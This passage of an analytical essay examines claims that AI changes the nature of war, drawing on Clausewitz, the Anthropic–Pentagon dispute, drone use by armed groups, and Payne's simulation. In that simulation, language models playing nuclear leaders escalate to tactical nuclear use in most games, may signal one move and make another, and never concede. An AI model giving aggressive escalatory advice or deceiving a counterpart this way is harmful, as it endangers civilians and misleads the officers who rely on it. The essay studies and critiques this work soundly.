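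She contrasts this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had several days to write to each other, hesitate and back down. She warns that leaders in a future crisis might have minutes or even seconds.

An episode from the Cuban Missile Crisis supports her argument. On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had expected to answer such an attack by bombing a missile site, but Kennedy held back. An automated system programmed to return fire would have struck back.

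But slow technology was only part of the reason leaders had days to decide in 1962. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike partly to give Khrushchev time to think, and better targeting software would not have prevented that choice. Nuclear powers have also faced very short deadlines for decades, since a long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Leaders are most tempted to fire quickly when they fear losing their weapons if they wait. Missile submarines reduce that fear because they are hard to find. AI could therefore damage stability more by locating submarines than by speeding up decisions, and it could help if it made false alarms easier to recognise.

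De Roucy-Rochegonde concedes that no war has yet tested her scenario, in which two sides' AI systems drive each other to escalate. Ukraine has Western support and faces a Russia that lags behind in AI, while Iran could not respond to the AI-assisted campaign against it with a similar one. These wars show only that software can speed up one side's attacks, so she turned to a simulation for evidence of mutual escalation.

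### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21. Payne loosely based the two fictional countries on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an actual move, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Each option had a hidden score, and the side with the higher score generally gained territory in proportion to the gap. A large enough lead won the game. Payne also included accidents. A nuclear-level move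 had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached the level of strategic nuclear threats, such as a threat to destroy cities. The rates for each model are lower, because a game counts towards the overall figure if either player reached the threshold.

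| Share of each model's games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic nuclear threat or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice. After an opponent's tactical strike or worse, the models de-escalated in 18% of cases. An appendix gives a lower figure, 14% (four of 28 cases). Both rates are low, but they are based on few cases. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

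De Roucy-Rochegonde reported the main figures correctly. She added that the machines treat nuclear weapons as merely a tool, without considering any moral threshold. This description fits Claude and Gemini better than GPT-5.2, which tried to limit its strikes to military targets and avoid population centres.

The design of the game encouraged escalation. The more aggressive side usually gained ground, and threats against cities brought little territory until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. The models did not see the scores but did see the results of earlier turns. Some of the instructions also encouraged escalation. One scenario stated that the side that struck first would "likely survive and dominate", and another that defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders. A model that escalated under these conditions may simply have been trying to win.

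The rules do not fully explain the results, however. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about the loyalty of allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Claude and Gemini escalated quickly in the same scenario. Differences between the models clearly mattered, but 21 games are too few to measure them precisely. Payne also did not have people play the same game for comparison.

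The simulation is also a poor test of de Roucy-Rochegonde's argument about speed. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline, but the deadline did not shorten the time for each decision. It was a final turn after which the losing side could not recover. The models deliberated at length before they escalated, writing about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times the length of the recorded deliberations of Kennedy's advisers in 1962.

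Payne wrote that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. In a real command system, a model would more likely advise leaders who have other advisers, allies to consult and a population to protect. The game also left out the sensors and early-warning systems that would set off the rapid exchanges de Roucy-Rochegonde fears. The game is better evidence of a narrower danger, that officers who ask a language model for options in a crisis might receive aggressive advice. Researchers would need to run an experiment with human officers to find out whether they would follow it.

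## Reviews of the book and the debate over the nature of war

No full review of de Roucy-Rochegonde's book seems to be available. A biographical note above her September 2026 article in *Politique étrangère* mentions the book, but the mention is not independent because her employer, Ifri, publishes the journal.

The article belongs to a debate that began before the book, about whether AI changes the nature of war or only its character. In *L'Intelligence artificielle révolutionnera-t-elle l'art de la guerre ?*, published in the same journal, Noël (2018) asked the milder question of whether AI would revolutionise the art of war.

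### Nature and character

The terms "nature" and "character" come from readers of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* was published after his death in 1831. The nature of war is what never changes about it, and its character is the form it takes in a given period. De Roucy-Rochegonde summarised Clausewitz as saying that war is always an act of violence that serves a political purpose, and that it always meets "friction", the resistance of reality to plans.

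Clausewitz also described a "trinity" of forces in war: the passions of the people, the reasoning of the political leaders who set the war's aims, and the "free activity of the soul", through which a commander copes with chance and danger. AI seems most likely to affect the commander's part.

Clausewitz drew the line between nature and character less firmly than the debate suggests. In the German text, he compared war to a chameleon because it changes its nature a little in each case, but the best-known English translation replaces "nature" with "characteristics". He also expected the three forces to vary in strength from war to war, so a weaker role for commanders would fit within his theory. AI would contradict the theory only if it removed one of the forces altogether or made war something other than violence for a political purpose.

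### The case for continuity

The war in Ukraine resembles the Battle of the Somme in many ways, with armies fighting over trenches and barbed wire and gaining ground metre by metre. Drones have made the strip along the front as deadly as machine guns and artillery made no man's land in 1916. De Roucy-Rochegonde also cited the American strategist Peter Singer, who compares today's wars with the Spanish Civil War, in which both sides dug trenches and used rifles while tanks, radio and aircraft were coming into use. She pointed out that such comparisons can support either side of the debate. Trench fighting may make a coming change harder to see, as it did in Spain, or today's wars may look old because AI matters less than its promoters think.

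Killing from a distance also has a long history, from the sling and the bow to the missile and the drone. New weapons have often caused alarm. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council tried to ban the crossbow as "hateful to God". On this view AI is simply the latest step, although de Roucy-Rochegonde thought it might go further by also distancing attackers from any awareness of the strike.

People expected the machine gun to make attacks impossible, aircraft to win wars without ground troops and the atomic bomb to make war obsolete. These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust bold forecasts, but they are only weak evidence about AI. The nuclear prediction was also partly right, since the United States and the Soviet Union never fought an open war against each other.

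In the same issue, the journal's editors leaned towards continuity in the nature of war. They argued in Politique étrangère's *Éditorial* (2026) that soldiers and control of the ground were no less decisive after the tactical surprises in Ukraine, and that overwhelming technical superiority had brought the United States and Israel no decisive result in Iran. One reason, according to a summary of Sophia Mahroug's article in Ifri's *On (New) War* (2026), is that the Iranian regime had prepared for the killing of its leaders by decentralising. It survived the death of Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, and excellent targeting did not break its will.

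### The case for rupture

In the traditional arms business, the state decides what it needs, a company builds it and the army uses it. De Roucy-Rochegonde argued that the war in Ukraine had disrupted this process. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, went to Kyiv in June 2022 to offer his company's services, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Starlink soon followed. The companies gained a testing ground, battlefield data and the right to advertise their products as "combat proven". Swarmer, a start-up whose AI-coordinated drone swarms have fought at the front since spring 2024, develops in months what would take a traditional arms programme a decade.

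Technology companies also want a larger share of the US defence budget, which is about $900 billion for 2026. In a 2026 Ifri briefing, Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde wrote that they are competing for it with established contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Boeing.

Julien Nocetti, an associate researcher at Ifri, was more cautious about calling this "privatised war". In Politique étrangère's *3 questions à Julien Nocetti* (2026), he said that private military companies have long supplied fighters under contract, whereas technology companies do no fighting but supply infrastructure that armies depend on. He argued that this structural dependence gives the companies a veto in practice. He gave the example of SpaceX, whose power to restrict or refuse access to its Starlink satellite network may have influenced Ukrainian operations without any clear state mandate.

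Armed groups have gained new weapons too. According to figures de Roucy-Rochegonde gave, 10 non-state groups had access to armed drones in 2010, while 469 used them in attacks in 2025, 58 for the first time. She also cited a July 2026 report from Cambridge that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, now uses AI for tasks ranging from propaganda to making explosives. She concluded that algorithmic firepower was escaping the state's monopoly on organised violence. However, the drones those 469 groups used did not necessarily involve AI. Rebels also fought states long before drones or AI existed, and Clausewitz devoted a chapter of *On War* to popular uprisings.

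Her last example of rupture was combat without exposed soldiers. Mark Milley, formerly the most senior US general, estimated in 2024 that robots would make up 25% to 30% of American forces by 2039. In 2020 his British counterpart wanted 30,000 "robot soldiers" by 2030, about a quarter of the planned force. Under either figure, people would still make up most of the force. Martin Motte, quoted in a booklet from the Institut Diderot (2026), rejected the idea that armies could ever delegate combat entirely to robots.

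### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

De Roucy-Rochegonde's main example of a supplier limiting a state is Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. On 4 March 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. De Roucy-Rochegonde wrote that, whatever the outcome of the legal dispute, a private company had in practice vetoed a state's use of a military capability. War can be a continuation of policy only if the state controls its own means, and she asked what happens when the state needs its suppliers' consent.

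"Veto" is probably too strong a word, because Anthropic could withhold only its own product and the government penalised it for trying to set conditions. The Pentagon has also been signing contracts with other suppliers (Google, Meta, Palantir and Anduril), according to Ifri's *Le virage militaire de la tech*.

Starlink is a better example of a veto, because Ukraine had no ready substitute for it. But dependence on private suppliers is an old problem, and conflicts that involved it still counted as wars. Sixteenth-century kings, for example, could not fight for long without loans from bankers, who could refuse.

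### Her answer: AI changes the people who wage war

De Roucy-Rochegonde suggested that the debate gets stuck because people look for the nature of war in war itself, apart from the human beings who wage it. War is an act of human will, as Clausewitz held. AI changes people's judgement, their capacity to act and their attitude to killing, and so, she argued, it changes the nature of war. In her view, people lose discernment as AI gives them more power, and their will is reduced to approving what a system proposes. She based her conclusion on these changes in people rather than on suppliers or armed groups.

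The evidence that AI changes people in this way is limited, and consists mainly of the reports of hasty approvals and the research on cognitive offloading. Even if it does, her conclusion follows only if AI changes the thing in people that makes war what it is. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds because the software recommended it exercises much less judgement than one who has studied the target for a day, but his government still wants something from the enemy, the enemy still resists, and people still die. Infantrymen who left their trenches to attack in 1916 also had very little room for judgement.

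She also suggested that uncertainty, another permanent feature of war according to Clausewitz, was hard to reconcile with algorithmic planning. The Minab strike suggests that the two can coexist, since a mistake based on old information is a familiar example of what Clausewitz called friction.

Her argument would be much stronger if AI made the top-level decisions, such as what a war is for and when to stop it. Violence might then no longer serve anyone's policy. Supporters of continuity reply, as she reported, that AI never takes part in the political choice to use force. Her imagined crisis of runaway escalation, which has not happened, would be an exception, and Arendt's ruler with an army of robots might be another.

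De Roucy-Rochegonde ended by calling the change a "metamorphosis", perhaps the first in the history of war. The word comes from the Greek for "form", and she argued that going beyond a form means changing nature. But a word's origin can't settle whether the nature of war has changed, and a change of form sounds more like a change in war's character.

### Whether war needs mutual risk

De Roucy-Rochegonde took her argument about shared danger partly from Albert Camus, who wrote in *L'Homme révolté* (1951) of one life being given in exchange for another. In her reading, only someone who is ready to die may kill. Camus was writing about the Russian revolutionaries of 1905, who assassinated officials and accepted execution for it, so the passage is an awkward basis for a soldier's right to kill. The law of war does not require equal danger, so a gunner far behind the front has the same right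 to fight as an infantryman.

She drew on the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's claim that weapons are the essence of the combatants, and that this essence appears only when each side faces the other's weapons. She inferred that understanding a weapon requires being its target as well as using it. She added that Clausewitz's image of war as a duel assumes two wills that perceive and test each other. A robot that replaces a fighter would break both conditions. The Institut Diderot booklet draws the opposite conclusion from another of Hegel's remarks, that death is the "absolute master". It argues that since war always ends in death, mortals will always be the ones who fight.

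Artillery had not entirely removed mutual risk from war. A gunner in 1916 rarely saw the men he killed, but their guns could reach him too. In the Second World War, about 44% of the aircrew in Britain's Bomber Command died, but by 1999 NATO could bomb Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. According to figures that the military historian Hew Strachan (2026) collected in *War and Technology*, the NATO side lost 7,391 people in Afghanistan, including civilians and contractors, while the Taliban lost around 100,000, or about 14 for each death on the NATO side.

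Mutual risk therefore seems to depend more on the balance of strength than on a weapon's range. In Ukraine, where the sides are more evenly matched, each hunts the other's drone pilots. De Roucy-Rochegonde could fairly reply that the pilots over Yugoslavia still faced some danger, since the defenders shot down two aircraft, whereas an army of robots might face none. That would greatly change the military profession, and she cited fears of a "war without virtue" in which courage and loyalty lose their place. But if one-sided killing were enough to change the nature of war, it would have done so before AI.

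### Strachan and Gautier

Strachan expects new technology to change war gradually, because armies must combine it with old equipment and enemies adapt. The pilots of some drones cannot see through mist or rain, many drones carry only small payloads, and soldiers can hide underground. He names three developments that could change war more suddenly: the use of nuclear weapons, software that coordinates attacks from land, sea, air and space within seconds, and artificial general intelligence, which would outperform people at most kinds of mental work.

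Strachan thinks war without violence would no longer be war. His test is whether people die, while de Roucy-Rochegonde is also concerned with whether the attacker is in danger. If robots attacked a garrison and killed 50 soldiers at no risk to their owners, this would plainly be war by Strachan's test but would lack something essential by hers. Two robot armies destroying each other in an empty desert would fail both tests. Strachan expects combat to become more violent as long as human beings do the fighting. He suspects that greater precision encourages armies to use more firepower, perhaps because it gives them more legitimate targets.

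Strachan also raised the possibility that AGI will eventually make better decisions than commanders, in which case giving a human the last word could make decisions worse as well as slower. De Roucy-Rochegonde fears that officers will stop disagreeing with the machine, whereas Strachan suggests that their disagreement might one day do harm.

Louis Gautier, who headed France's General Secretariat for Defence and National Security from 2014 to 2018, is more impatient for change. In an interview published as *Revue nationale stratégique 2025* (2025), he said that a military revolution was under way. A year later he called for urgent reform of French doctrine and equipment to account for AI, according to the summary of his article in Politique étrangère's *Sommaire* (2026).

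A revolution in how armies fight is a change in war's character rather than its nature, so Gautier could be right even if de Roucy-Rochegonde is wrong. Gautier and Strachan disagree about the pace of change, which affects how quickly France should replace what it has. The French army's first robotic combat unit, Pendragon, is due from summer 2027 with about 15 ground robots and 60 drones, a small addition to a force that will still consist mostly of soldiers.
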